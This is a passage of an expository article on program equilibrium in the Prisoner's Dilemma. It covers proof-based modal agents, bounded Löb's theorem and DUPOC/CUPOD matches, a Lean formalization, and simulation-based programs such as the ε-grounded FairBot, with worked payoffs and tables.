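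Conversely, if some possible program defects against X while X cooperates, adding that program to the language lets a player earn 3, and two copies of X are no longer in equilibrium. The lemma therefore requires X to be unexploitable by every possible program. JustBot is unexploitable only among modal agents, so the lemma does not apply to it.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) presents two FairBots as a Nash equilibrium for any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. The lemma also applies to CliqueBot, so an equilibrium that survives in larger languages may still lose cooperation when an opponent's program is rewritten. FairBot has both properties. For FairBot, the lemma depends on PA being sound, because an unsound system could prove that a defector cooperates.

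### No best modal agent

The earlier argument that no program is best against every opponent used an opponent that recognises a particular program by its text. Modal agents cannot do this, so the argument does not rule out a best modal agent, but Barasz and colleagues describe three other obstacles.

TrollBot cooperates with X if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot earns 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot earn 0. In general, if two modal agents act differently against some third agent W, another modal agent can cooperate with one and defect against the other based on how they act towards W. Any agent can therefore earn less against one opponent because it did well against another.

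JustBot is another obstacle. Among modal agents it does exactly as well as FairBot, so a ranking based only on matches between modal agents must rate the two equally. Against programs that are not modal agents, JustBot can cooperate with an opponent that defects against it, which FairBot never does.

The remaining obstacle is slow opponents. For each number K there is an agent, WaitFairBot, which cooperates with X if PA+K is consistent and proves that X cooperates with WaitFairBot. PA+K is in fact consistent, but the consistency condition is false at every world up to K, so WaitFairBot defects at all of them. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. They omitted the proof for length.

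Let X be a modal agent that always defects against DefectBot after some world in the chain, and choose K beyond that world. WaitFairBot acts like DefectBot up to world K, so X defects against WaitFairBot at world K, as it would against DefectBot. At every higher world, WaitFairBot's boxed condition requires X to have cooperated at world K. X did not, so the condition fails and WaitFairBot keeps defecting.

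CooperateBot cooperates at world K and earns 2 from the same opponent. A FairBot that searches PA+(K+1) also achieves mutual cooperation with this WaitFairBot. But no matter how strong FairBot's system is, it will fail to achieve mutual cooperation with some WaitFairBot that has a larger K.

Barasz and colleagues still consider PrudentBot good enough against the modal agents one might expect to meet. These include agents that ignore predictions, such as CooperateBot and DefectBot, and agents that use them sensibly, such as FairBot and PrudentBot. Barasz and colleagues do not expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally, but they have no formal version of this argument. They leave open whether some natural standard would make one modal agent the best.

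### How far the results reach

Barasz and colleagues answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Their setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and even the versions that limit proof length might need intractably long computations. People read one another far less exactly than these agents do. Governments and companies may be a closer match, but Barasz and colleagues do not think the results carry over to them straightforwardly. They claim only to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

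LaVictoire and colleagues add that more realistic agents would hold probabilistic beliefs and use inductive as well as deductive reasoning. A FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, however likely cooperation is. Levine mentions logical induction as a way to express partial confidence. Logical induction assigns changing prices, which work like probabilities, to sentences that nobody has yet proved or disproved. An agent could use the price of "my opponent cooperates" while it looks for a proof.

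In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a FairBot has one obvious outcome to look for, mutual cooperation. Other games may not have one. In the Battle of the Sexes, one player's program might look for a proof that both will choose the opera, and the other's for a proof that both will choose football. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game they play into a coordination or bargaining problem, but do not help to solve it. They find it harder to imagine how programs that read one another's code would settle on a division when three players must split a fixed prize by majority agreement.

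## Proof search with a length limit

FairBot relies on an oracle, but a version that checks only proofs up to a fixed length is an ordinary program that a player can submit. The limit raises a new question: does a true statement about the opponent have a proof short enough to find? For some pairs of programs, nobody knows. (The worked numbers and derivations here come from no cited paper, except where a source is named.)

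### Two programs with opposite defaults

Critch and colleagues define two programs for each whole number k. DUPOC(k) is the earlier DupocBot with its proofs limited to k symbols. CUPOD(k), "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent defects against it, and otherwise cooperates.

The length limit can change the result. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot and earns −1, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten symbols. CUPOD(10⁹) finds such a proof and defects.

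For large k, two DUPOCs cooperate with each other, while two CUPODs defect against each other. This is surprising because CUPOD looks like the friendlier program. If the proof system is sound, CUPOD never defects against a cooperator, and DUPOC never cooperates with a defector.

DUPOC cooperates with its copy, but only after finding a proof that the copy will cooperate. This looks like an endless regress that no finite proof could contain. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do. After five minutes of discussion, about 95% guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect.

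### Löb's theorem for short proofs

The answer comes from a version of Löb's theorem that Critch proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Write □ₖφ for "φ has a proof of at most k symbols", and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose the proof system can prove, for every k above some threshold, that

□ₖ p(k) → p(k).

Then the system proves p(k) for every k above a second threshold. The full theorem allows a limit smaller than k inside the box, provided the limit grows fast enough compared with the logarithm of k.

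Let p(k) be the statement "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, DUPOC(k) finds it and cooperates, so p(k) is true. The system can prove this implication from DUPOC's definition. By the theorem, two DUPOCs therefore cooperate for every large enough k. If p(k) is instead "CUPOD(k) defects against its copy", the same argument shows that two CUPODs defect.

Critch and colleagues make four assumptions about the proof system:

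- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k in about log k symbols.
- Proofs can introduce abbreviations.
- If a proof has ℓ symbols, the system can verify it in a second proof of at most a constant times ℓ symbols.

The theorem's proof uses a self-referential sentence, as the proof of Löb's original theorem does. Choose a function g(k) that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that verifying a proof of g(k) symbols takes far fewer than k symbols. Let ψ(k) be a sentence that the system proves equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)".

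1. Suppose ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols. The system can verify that proof and combine the result with ψ(k) to prove p(k). For large k, all this takes fewer than k symbols, so □ₖp(k) holds. By assumption, p(k) is then true.
2. This reasoning proves ψ(k) for all large k at once, in a single general proof of fixed length.
3. Applying the general proof to a particular k adds only about log k symbols, mostly to write k down. For large k, the result has fewer than g(k) symbols, so ψ(k) has a proof of the required length and p(k) follows.

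There is no regress, because the proof uses only the fact that each program cooperates once it finds a proof, and does not trace either program's search. The order of the search doesn't matter. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs tried this proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second.

The theorem does not give the threshold for k. Duclaux and colleagues show that one common proof system needs neither abbreviations nor the assumption about verifying proofs. In place of the assumption, they prove that verification is bounded by a polynomial of degree 16 in the length of the proof. This is enough because the argument only verifies proofs that are very short compared with k. But the bound guarantees little at practical sizes because, ignoring constants, (log₂ k)¹⁶ does not fall below k until k is about 3 × 10³². The real threshold may be far lower, since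 16 is only an upper bound on the degree.

### Programs that also randomise

Critch and colleagues also describe a DUPOC that cooperates with probability *q* if it proves that the opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. When two copies play each other and k is large, each cooperates with probability *q*. Both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, or *q*² if their random draws are independent.

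A small change to this program gives equilibria throughout the four-sided region of payoffs in the running Prisoner's Dilemma. Player 1's program cooperates with probability *a* if it proves that the opponent cooperates with probability at least *b*, and otherwise defects. Player 2's program does the same with *a* and *b* swapped. By the bounded theorem, both searches succeed for large k, and the payoffs are 3*b* − *a* and 3*a* − *b*. If player 2 switches to a program that cooperates with probability less than *b*, player 1's program defects and player 2 earns at most 0. Cooperating with probability greater than *b* only lowers player 2's payoff. The pair is therefore an equilibrium whenever *a* and *b* are fractions that give both players at least 0.

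Tennenholtz's text comparisons reach the same region, but with proof search the opponent can write its program in any way that allows a short enough proof. The players must still agree on the numbers, though a mismatch does no harm if each program offers at least what the other demands.

### Does the programming language matter?

Critch and colleagues claim that their results hold in any programming language. The 2016 paper supports this claim with a theorem about programs that differ in text and in limit. A program is G-fair if it cooperates whenever some proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols shows that its opponent cooperates, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's text. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate once both of their values of k exceed some threshold.

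The allowance G is there because a proof about a program has to name that program. If naming the opponent takes ten million symbols, a program with a limit of one million cannot prove anything about it. Plain DUPOC lacks this allowance, so two DUPOCs with very different limits may defect against each other.

The claim therefore holds only when the limits are large enough, and the threshold depends on the language. A proof about a Python program must include the rules for how Python runs, which adds a fixed number of symbols. If two DUPOCs have limits just above the threshold in one language, rewriting one of them in another language could raise the threshold above those limits. The theorem also assumes that both programs search for proofs in the same formal system.

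Critch and colleagues add that their results may not apply to agents that cannot represent their own reasoning and its cost. They expect agents with general reasoning ability to be able to do this, but they argue for it by analogy with proofs and do not prove it.

They acknowledge in a footnote that earlier results, including Tennenholtz's, may also carry over to other languages. CliqueBot carries over, but it cooperates only with a copy written in its own language.

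### DUPOC against CUPOD

The bounded theorem does not determine what happens when DUPOC(k) plays CUPOD(k), because neither program's cooperation or defection is self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates for large k. Swapping C and D turns one program into the other, which suggests that they take opposite actions, but the swap does not change the proof checker, and a proof about C might be longer than the matching proof about D.

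Duclaux and colleagues remove this obstacle by specifying a proof system, S, that treats the two actions alike. S is Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols, c_C and c_D, for the actions, and an axiom stating that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which. Swapping the symbols in this axiom also gives an axiom, so swapping them throughout a proof in S gives a proof, of exactly the same length, of the statement with the symbols swapped.

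Duclaux and colleagues also name each program by an expression that contains the action symbols, so that swapping c_C and c_D turns DUPOC's name into CUPOD's. If a statement identified DUPOC by an ordinary number, the swap would leave that number unchanged, and the new statement would still be about DUPOC.

DUPOC searches for a proof of "CUPOD cooperates with DUPOC", and CUPOD searches for a proof of "DUPOC defects against CUPOD". Swapping the two programs and the two actions turns one statement into the other, so S has a proof of at most k symbols for both or for neither. If both had one, DUPOC would cooperate even though S had proved that it defects, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail, and by default DUPOC defects and earns 3, while CUPOD cooperates and earns −1.

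This holds for every k. The two statements are true, but neither program can prove the one it is looking for within its limit. The chain of worlds used for modal agents gives the same result for versions of these programs without a length limit. The conjecture remains open for bounded programs that use a less symmetrical proof system.

Two CUPODs are therefore not an equilibrium in a language that contains DUPOC, because a player who switches to DUPOC earns 3 instead of 0. Critch and colleagues infer that if two institutions cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, disclosing their inner workings to each other could make both defect. They suggest that an institution adopt a policy like DUPOC's before making such a disclosure.

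### A conditional that always holds

Critch and colleagues designed DIMCID(k) ("defect if my cooperation implies defection") to pre-empt exploitation. It defects if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that, if it cooperates, the opponent defects. Otherwise it cooperates. One easy example they give is that DIMCID(k) and CooperateBot cooperate with each other.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that this example is wrong. Against any given opponent, DIMCID(k) defects once k is large enough. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects can be extended in a few steps to a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects". DIMCID would find that second proof and defect. Since a proof that DIMCID defects would lead it to defect, the bounded theorem implies that it does defect, whatever the opponent does. DUPOC also defects against DIMCID, which answers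 another open problem that Critch and colleagues listed.

CIMCIC(k), "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", avoids this problem. A proof that CIMCIC defects would also prove that its cooperation implies its opponent's, because a conditional with a false premise is true. Finding that proof would make CIMCIC cooperate, so in a sound system no such proof can be short enough for CIMCIC to find. Critch and colleagues show that CIMCIC cannot be exploited and that, for large k, it cooperates with its copy and with DUPOC.

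### Checking the results by machine

An error of this kind is easy to miss, so Duclaux and colleagues formalized their theory in Lean 4, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small program checks every step. Their code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems. About 96,000 of those lines are for the degree-16 bound on verifying proofs. Language-model agents wrote most of the code over about two months.

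A reader does not have to trust the agents, because the kernel checks every proof. But the kernel does not check whether a definition captures the intended idea. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions that a reader has to check, such as those of proof length and a program's action.

The outcomes of matches were proved in Lean without running the programs, since an exhaustive proof search would take far too long. Twelve programs make 78 pairs, counting each program against its own copy. For 69 of these pairs, the outcome is proved for all sufficiently large k, where k is the length limit shared by all programs. For the other nine, the proofs establish only which outcome follows from each possible answer to an open question about proof lengths.

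### Why nine matches remain undecided

Sometimes one program cooperates only because its proof search has failed. The opponent may then need a short proof of that failure, which may not exist.

A program can search for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy, then cooperate if it finds one and defect otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate and the proof would be wrong. In a sound system, the search must therefore fail. The program then defects against its copy, but no proof of at most k symbols shows this. So when a search for proofs of up to k symbols fails, there may be no proof of k symbols or fewer that it fails.

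Whether such a proof exists in a particular match can be an open question. CupodTrollBot(k) defects if it finds a proof that its opponent's text is exactly CUPOD(k), and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DUPOC(k), because the texts of DUPOC(k) and CUPOD(k) differ and its search fails. DUPOC(k) cooperates only if it can prove within k symbols that CupodTrollBot's search fails. Proving that the two texts differ is not enough, because if S contained a contradiction, every statement would be provable in S, including the false one that the texts are identical. DUPOC's proof must therefore show that no proof of up to about k symbols leads to a contradiction in S.

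Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols in S ends in a contradiction. S proves Con(n) for every fixed n, because there are only finitely many texts to check. Duclaux and colleagues cite a result of Friedman and Pudlák that the shortest proof has length at least n^ε for some fixed ε above 0. They know of no result that settles whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols.

In each of the nine matches, if the search succeeds, S has a short proof of Con(n). Showing that no such proof exists would therefore settle all nine, because every search would fail. If someone found a short proof, each match would still need checking, because the program's own proof must fit within the exact limit of k symbols.

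Each of the nine pairs includes DUPOC or CIMCIC, which cooperate only when they find a proof. CUPOD against CIMCIC depends on two proof searches and has three possible outcomes. The difficulty also depends on both players having the same limit. For any k, a DUPOC with a sufficiently larger limit can prove that CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates with it, and so cooperates too.

### PrudentBot with a limit

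Critch and colleagues asked whether PrudentBot has a version with limited proof search. Duclaux and colleagues define one that cooperates if it finds proofs of at most k symbols each that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Its results depend on whether the necessary short proofs exist. In each pair below, PrudentBot's action comes first.

| Opponent | No short proofs | Short proofs exist |
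|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| CUPOD | D, C | D, D |
| DUPOC | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot | D, D | C, C |

PrudentBot cooperates with its copy only if it finds a short proof that the copy's search fails against DefectBot. If no such proof exists, bounded PrudentBot defects against all 14 programs that Duclaux and colleagues tested. Two PrudentBots then earn 0 each instead of 2.

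The unlimited PrudentBot avoids this problem by using a stronger system, PA+1, for its second test. Duclaux and colleagues write that a bounded program can only move to a larger budget, which is true of their language, where programs search for proofs only in S. In S plus the axiom "S is consistent", a single general proof shows that PrudentBot(k) defects against DefectBot for every k, and applying it to a particular k takes only about log k more symbols. If the language also let programs search in this system, the second test would succeed for large k, and two such PrudentBots would cooperate by the bounded theorem. The proof systems a language offers can therefore determine whether prudent programs cooperate.

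### Eight programs as a small language

Duclaux and colleagues also studied a game in which players can choose only from eight programs. Five of them, CooperateBot, DefectBot, TitForTatBot, OBot and DUPOC, appeared in an earlier payoff table. The others are CUPOD, DBot and EBot. DBot runs its opponent against DefectBot and plays the opposite of the opponent's move. EBot defects against any program that cooperates with DefectBot, and otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with another test program. DUPOC's matches with DBot and EBot are among the undecided ones, and Duclaux and colleagues first assume that no short proofs exist.

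If players may randomise over programs, the library has 21 extreme equilibria, which fall into three groups. Extreme equilibria are the corner points from which one can build all the others.

| Corner mixtures for either player | Chance that both cooperate | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC alone | 1 | 2 |
| 2/3 CooperateBot, 1/3 DUPOC | 1 | 2 |
| 2/3 TitForTatBot, 1/3 DUPOC | 1 | 2 |
| 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot, 1/9 DUPOC | 1 | 2 |
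| 1/2 CooperateBot, 1/3 OBot, 1/6 EBot | 11/18 | 3/2 |
| DefectBot alone | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 DefectBot, 1/3 OBot | 0 | 0 |

Within a group, each player can use any mixture, which gives 4 × 4 + 1 + 2 × 2 = 21 pairs.

The mixtures in the cooperative group must satisfy two conditions. Suppose a player's opponent uses CooperateBot with probability *c*, TitForTatBot with probability *t* and DUPOC the rest of the time. Switching to DefectBot earns the player 3*c*, which must be at most 2, so *c* can be at most 2/3. This is the one-third rule again. Switching to OBot earns 2*c* + 3*t*, which must also be at most 2. The four corners of the region satisfying both conditions are the four cooperative mixtures in the table. DUPOC's share is at least 1/9 in all of them, and no other program appears in every cooperative equilibrium. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot can be part of a cooperative equilibrium only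 if enough players use a program that punishes defectors.

To see which equilibria a population might reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated replicator dynamics, a simple model of evolution. Programs meet at random, and a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average. All 1,000 simulations, each with random starting shares, ended in full cooperation. CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and DUPOC all survived in 955 runs, and DUPOC ended every run with a share of at least 15%.

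Mutual defection is an equilibrium, but DUPOC can invade it. DUPOC and DefectBot both earn 0 against DefectBot, and DUPOC earns 2 against another DUPOC. These simulations deduct nothing from DUPOC's payoff for its proof searches, and a deduction could remove this small advantage.

### How far the result depends on the library

The same three groups appear in the libraries of seven, ten and twelve programs mentioned earlier, but the results of the simulations vary more.

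| Library | Extreme equilibria | Simulations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven programs (without CUPOD) | 21 | 100% |
| Eight programs | 21 | 100% |
| Ten programs (adds two trolls) | 35 | 97.5% |
| Twelve programs (also adds CIMCIC and DIMDID) | 69 | 100% |

The two trolls are CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot, which cooperate with every program except the one in their name. DupocTrollBot cooperates even with DefectBot, which earns 3 from it while DUPOC earns 0. In 23 of the 1,000 simulations with ten programs, DUPOC became so rare that the population was still defecting after an extremely long run. Adding CIMCIC restored full cooperation every time. It acts as DUPOC does towards all eight original programs, but its text is different, so DupocTrollBot does not recognise it. (DIMDID is CIMCIC with the actions swapped.)

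Duclaux and colleagues also repeated the eight-program analysis assuming that the short proofs do exist. DUPOC then cooperates with DBot and EBot instead of exploiting them. Two more equilibria appear, in which both players cooperate with probability 14/27 and 43/147, respectively. Of 1,000 simulations, 959 reached full cooperation and 41 were still at full defection at the end.

They describe the fully cooperative group as unchanged in this case. Its outcome is unchanged, but its set of mixtures must shrink because DBot now earns 3 against CooperateBot and 2 against DUPOC. DBot therefore earns 8/3 against the mixture of 2/3 CooperateBot and 1/3 DUPOC, which is no longer an equilibrium strategy. CooperateBot can be part of an equilibrium mixture only if TitForTatBot is at least a third as common as CooperateBot. Two DUPOCs remain an equilibrium.

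## Programs that run their opponent

A proof search is of little use if nobody can prove anything about the opponent's code, which may be the case for a large neural network. A program can still run such an opponent and observe what it does. Cooper and colleagues call a program simulationist if it uses the other players' programs only by running them, either on one another or on further simulationist programs. It receives the resulting action and never the text, so it treats any two opponents that behave alike the same way. (The worked numbers and derivations here come from no cited paper, except where a source is named.)

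The restriction on what a program may run its opponents against prevents it from getting information about their text indirectly. Suppose player 1's program could run player 2's program against a test program whose action depends on its opponent's text. If player 2's program copies its opponents, it would copy the test program's action, and player 1 would learn something about the text of player 2's program.

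### Copying the result of a simulated match

CopyBot, which runs its opponent and copies the result, never finishes against its own copy. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, repaired it with a small random chance of stopping. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, has two steps:

1. With probability ε, cooperate.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against ε-grounded FairBot and take the action it takes.

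When two of these programs meet, the first may run the second, which may run the first again, and so on. Each run ends the chain with probability ε, so the chain goes more than n runs deep with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ⁺¹. This shrinks to zero as n grows, so the programs stop with probability 1. The expected depth d satisfies d = (1 − ε)(1 + d), because with probability 1 − ε there is one nested run followed by a chain of the same kind. Solving gives d = (1 − ε)/ε, which is nine nested runs when ε is 0.1. The innermost run cooperates and every other run copies it, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

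Only one of the two programs needs a positive ε, so even CopyBot finishes against an ε-grounded FairBot.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. In his program, the earlier rounds are simulated, and only the outermost run counts. He turns other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs the same way, and the programs inherit properties of the original strategies.

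In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan (2026) objects that a small ε makes the programs run each other many times needlessly. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a clever compiler could avoid most of this work. If it recognised the opponent as another ε-grounded FairBot, it could draw the depth of the chain of simulations at random without running them, or return cooperation immediately.

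### How large ε can be

Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *q* in the running Prisoner's Dilemma, both in the real match and in the simulated one. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and the opponent earns

3[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's payoff rises with *q* and reaches its maximum of 2 when the opponent always cooperates. Two ε-grounded FairBots are therefore an equilibrium for every ε up to 2/3. The one-third rule applies again here, since an opponent that switches to defection lowers the program's chance of cooperating by 1 − ε, which must be at least one third.

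A small ε means long chains, and a large one means generous treatment of defectors.

| ε | Expected nested runs against a copy | DefectBot earns | ε-grounded FairBot earns against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 | 2 | −2/3 |

The program can be exploited, because it sometimes cooperates with a defector. The formula still holds for every opponent that behaves the same way in simulation as in the real game, whatever its text or method. Adding any such program to the language therefore does not break the equilibrium.

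### Programs that notice a simulation

An opponent that can tell when it is being simulated breaks the equilibrium by cooperating in simulation and defecting in the real match. The ε-grounded FairBot then always cooperates and earns −1, while the opponent earns 3.

An opponent that detects simulations less reliably may not gain by defecting in the real match. Suppose it detects a simulation with probability *d* and never mistakes the real match for one. It cooperates when it detects a simulation and otherwise defects. This lowers the ε-grounded FairBot's chance of cooperating by (1 − ε)(1 − *d*), so the opponent gains only if this is less than one third. With ε = 0.1, it must detect more than about 63% of simulations.

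In the formal model, a program cannot tell whether it is being simulated, because it receives the same kind of input either way. Cooper and colleagues compare this to a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round, so players never know whether the current round is the last. On an actual computer, a program might be able to tell from the clock, the memory or the number of programs already running, so whoever runs the programs has to hide these signals.

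Simulating the opponent in a different match is riskier, because the opponent can tell which program it is playing. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that runs its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. This was meant to check whether the opponent is "nice" without nested simulation. But an opponent can pass the test and still exploit the program by cooperating only with programs that ignore their input. The ε-grounded FairBot avoids this exploit because it simulates the actual match.

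The same post points out that time limits also interfere with simulation. Its BudgetBot is a CopyBot that defects if the simulation takes more than a second. Suppose it meets an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.01, and a second is enough for 100 nested runs. The two programs alternate in the chain, and only the 50 runs of the ε-grounded FairBot can end it at random, so the chain ends in time with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Otherwise BudgetBot defects, although it would have cooperated without the time limit.

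### Opponents that always cooperate

Like FairBot, the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and earns 2 when it could earn 3 by defecting. Filan finds this regrettable because many things in the world, such as water bottles, behave the same way however one treats them. Oesterheld agrees that exploiting CooperateBot would be desirable, but argues that a CooperateBot submitted by a strategic player may be part of a larger scheme.

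In his example, a player chooses at random from a hierarchy of programs, picking level n with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. Level 0 is CooperateBot, and each higher level runs the opponent against the level below and copies the opponent's move. If the opponent cooperates with overall probability *q*, its average payoff is again 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*. An opponent that defects only against CooperateBot gains 1 when it meets level 0 but loses 3 when it meets level 1, which copies that defection. With ε = 0.1, it loses 0.17 on average.

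The calculation is different against a careless opponent. Oesterheld guesses that perhaps 30% of the programs in a tournament do not work as intended, and he would try to exploit them there. A player could check whether the opponent's code ever uses its input, but Oesterheld regards such checks as tricks. The player would like to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the player defected, and this question is hard even to define for a program whose code already fixes its action.

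### The limits of a single simulated action

Oesterheld's general construction replaces copying with any rule that reacts to the opponent's simulated action. With two players, the program receives only one action, with no indication of which round of the imagined repeated game it came from. It therefore cannot follow a rule such as "defect forever after one defection".

Cooper and colleagues show the drawback of this in a trust game. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 then returns either $4 (charitable) or $2 (greedy). The players would like to agree that player 1 sends the money and player 2 is greedy half the time, which gives each of them $3 on average. But if player 1's program runs player 2's and gets the greedy option, that result doesn't show whether player 2 is following the agreement. Punishing greed would therefore also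 punish player 2 for doing what was agreed, so Oesterheld's programs cannot support the arrangement.

With three players, the programs may never stop. If each program runs both of its opponents with probability 1 − ε, and ε is below 1/2, the expected number of simulations grows at each level. The probability *x* that the process stops is the smaller solution of *x* = ε + (1 − ε)*x*², which is ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.1, the programs stop only one time in nine.

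Running only one opponent, chosen at random, restores halting and is sometimes enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose each of three players either gives everyone 1, including themselves, or keeps 2. Cooper and colleagues show that if each program copies the action of the opponent it runs, universal cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/3. The programs don't need to identify the first defector, because defection punishes everyone.

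In another of their games, the punisher does need to know who defected first. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate by giving everyone 3 or defect by keeping 8. Player 1 can do nothing, move 3 from player 2 to player 3, or move 3 the other way. If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting, and player 3 can take back only 3 of that by defecting in return, so player 1 must also fine player 2. But if player 2's program defects when player 1's program simulates it, player 2 may have defected first or may be punishing player 3 for defecting one simulation further down. If player 1 fines the wrong player, the money goes to the one who defected first. Cooper and colleagues prove that no choice of simulation probabilities solves this problem.

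### Putting every simulation on a numbered step

Their solution is to control the random numbers that simulated programs receive. Each program gets an endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input and counts how many come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it is on step 1 and makes an opening move. Otherwise it runs every program, itself included, with some numbers removed from the front of the sequence, which puts the simulated programs on earlier steps.

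Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04.

| Numbers removed | Sequence the programs receive | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.04, … | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81, 0.04, … | 2 |
| 1 | 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | 3 |
| None (the real match) | 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, … | 4 |

The real program on step 4 can therefore react to what everyone did on steps 1 to 3. Nested runs always have a lower step number, so the chain is at most three deep. The programs still halt if players choose different values of ε.

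With three players, this example takes 63 runs if every program starts from scratch, but only nine of them are different. Cooper and colleagues show that, for small ε, the expected running time is infinite if the programs don't reuse results, even though they stop with probability 1. If the programs store and reuse results, the expected running time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

Numbering the steps solves the trust game. Player 2's program is charitable on odd steps and greedy on even ones, and player 1's program keeps the money if the step just before was odd and player 2 was greedy on it. For small ε, each player gets about $3. If player 2 is always greedy, player 1 keeps the money about half the time, and player 2's average payoff falls to about $2.

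### Three pirates with a shared random sequence

If all the programs receive the same random sequence, they are all on the same step, and the program game closely matches a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove a folk theorem. Their programs can reach any payoffs that a shared lottery could produce, provided each player gets strictly more than their own minimax payoff.

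One of their examples has three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer.

| Actions | Result |
|---|---|
| All cooperate | 10 each |
| One or two defect, nobody hires a lawyer | 14 for each defector, 0 for the rest |
| All three defect | 14 for pirates 1 and 2, 0 for pirate 3 |
| One hires a lawyer, the others cooperate | 9 for the client, 10 for each of the others |
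| One hires a lawyer, at least one defects | The same as if the client had cooperated |
| At least two hire lawyers | 9 each |

The pirates submit programs that cooperate if everyone has cooperated on all earlier steps and otherwise hire lawyers. A pirate whose first defection is on the real step gains 4, because the others respond only to defections on earlier steps. If the first defection is on an earlier, simulated step, both of the others hire lawyers and the pirate loses at least 1. The second case is (1 − ε)/ε times as likely as the first, because the programs cannot tell whether a step is real. Defecting is therefore unprofitable if 4 ≤ (1 − ε)/ε, that is, if ε ≤ 1/5.

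The programs may also have private random numbers, which could let a player behave unpredictably. Cooper and colleagues allow programs to punish an opponent for using these numbers. By Rice's theorem, no program can always decide whether an opponent's action depends on its private numbers, so their programs check only whether the opponent reads them.

The players can produce a shared sequence themselves by writing random seeds into their programs and combining them, as in the lottery of Kalai and colleagues. But a finite seed allows only a limited number of steps, and a program that could detect the last step could rule out being in a simulation and defect safely. Cooper and colleagues hope that with long seeds, detecting the last step would take too much computation.

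Filan worries about how much the players must agree on. Oesterheld concedes that the match with a repeated game depends on everyone using the same ε and the same random source. If players use different public sources, their situation is the same as having no shared randomness.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) studied a related setup in which players have a device that simulates all of them together. The simulated players usually have such a device too. Cooper and colleagues describe their programs as roughly a version of this device that needs no central operator.

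### What the programs can reach without a shared sequence

If each program has its own random sequence, the pirates can no longer keep everyone cooperating. Pirate 1 can submit a program that defects if the number immediately after the first one below ε is less than 3/4. Removing numbers from the front of the sequence never removes this number. So with probability 3/4, all of pirate 2's simulations of pirate 1 show defection, and otherwise none do. The same is true of pirate 3's simulations, independently of pirate 2's.

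If the other two respond to defection by hiring lawyers, there is a 9/16 chance that both hire them, in which case pirate 1 gets 9. Otherwise pirate 1 gets 14 after defecting and 10 after cooperating, which averages 13. Pirate 1's overall average is 10.75. If the others respond by defecting instead, pirate 1 averages about 10.66. Both averages are above 10, so universal cooperation is not an equilibrium.

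Cooper and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Suppose the players' strategies are s₁, …, sₙ, and player i deviates to s′ᵢ with probability *q*. Each opponent j can notice this with probability at most *q*, and then plays a punishment rⱼ that may depend on the action it observed. For each player i there must be punishments such that, for every *q* and s′ᵢ,

uᵢ(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ uᵢ((1 − *q*)sᵢ + *q*s′ᵢ, (1 − *q*)sⱼ + *q*rⱼ for every other player j).

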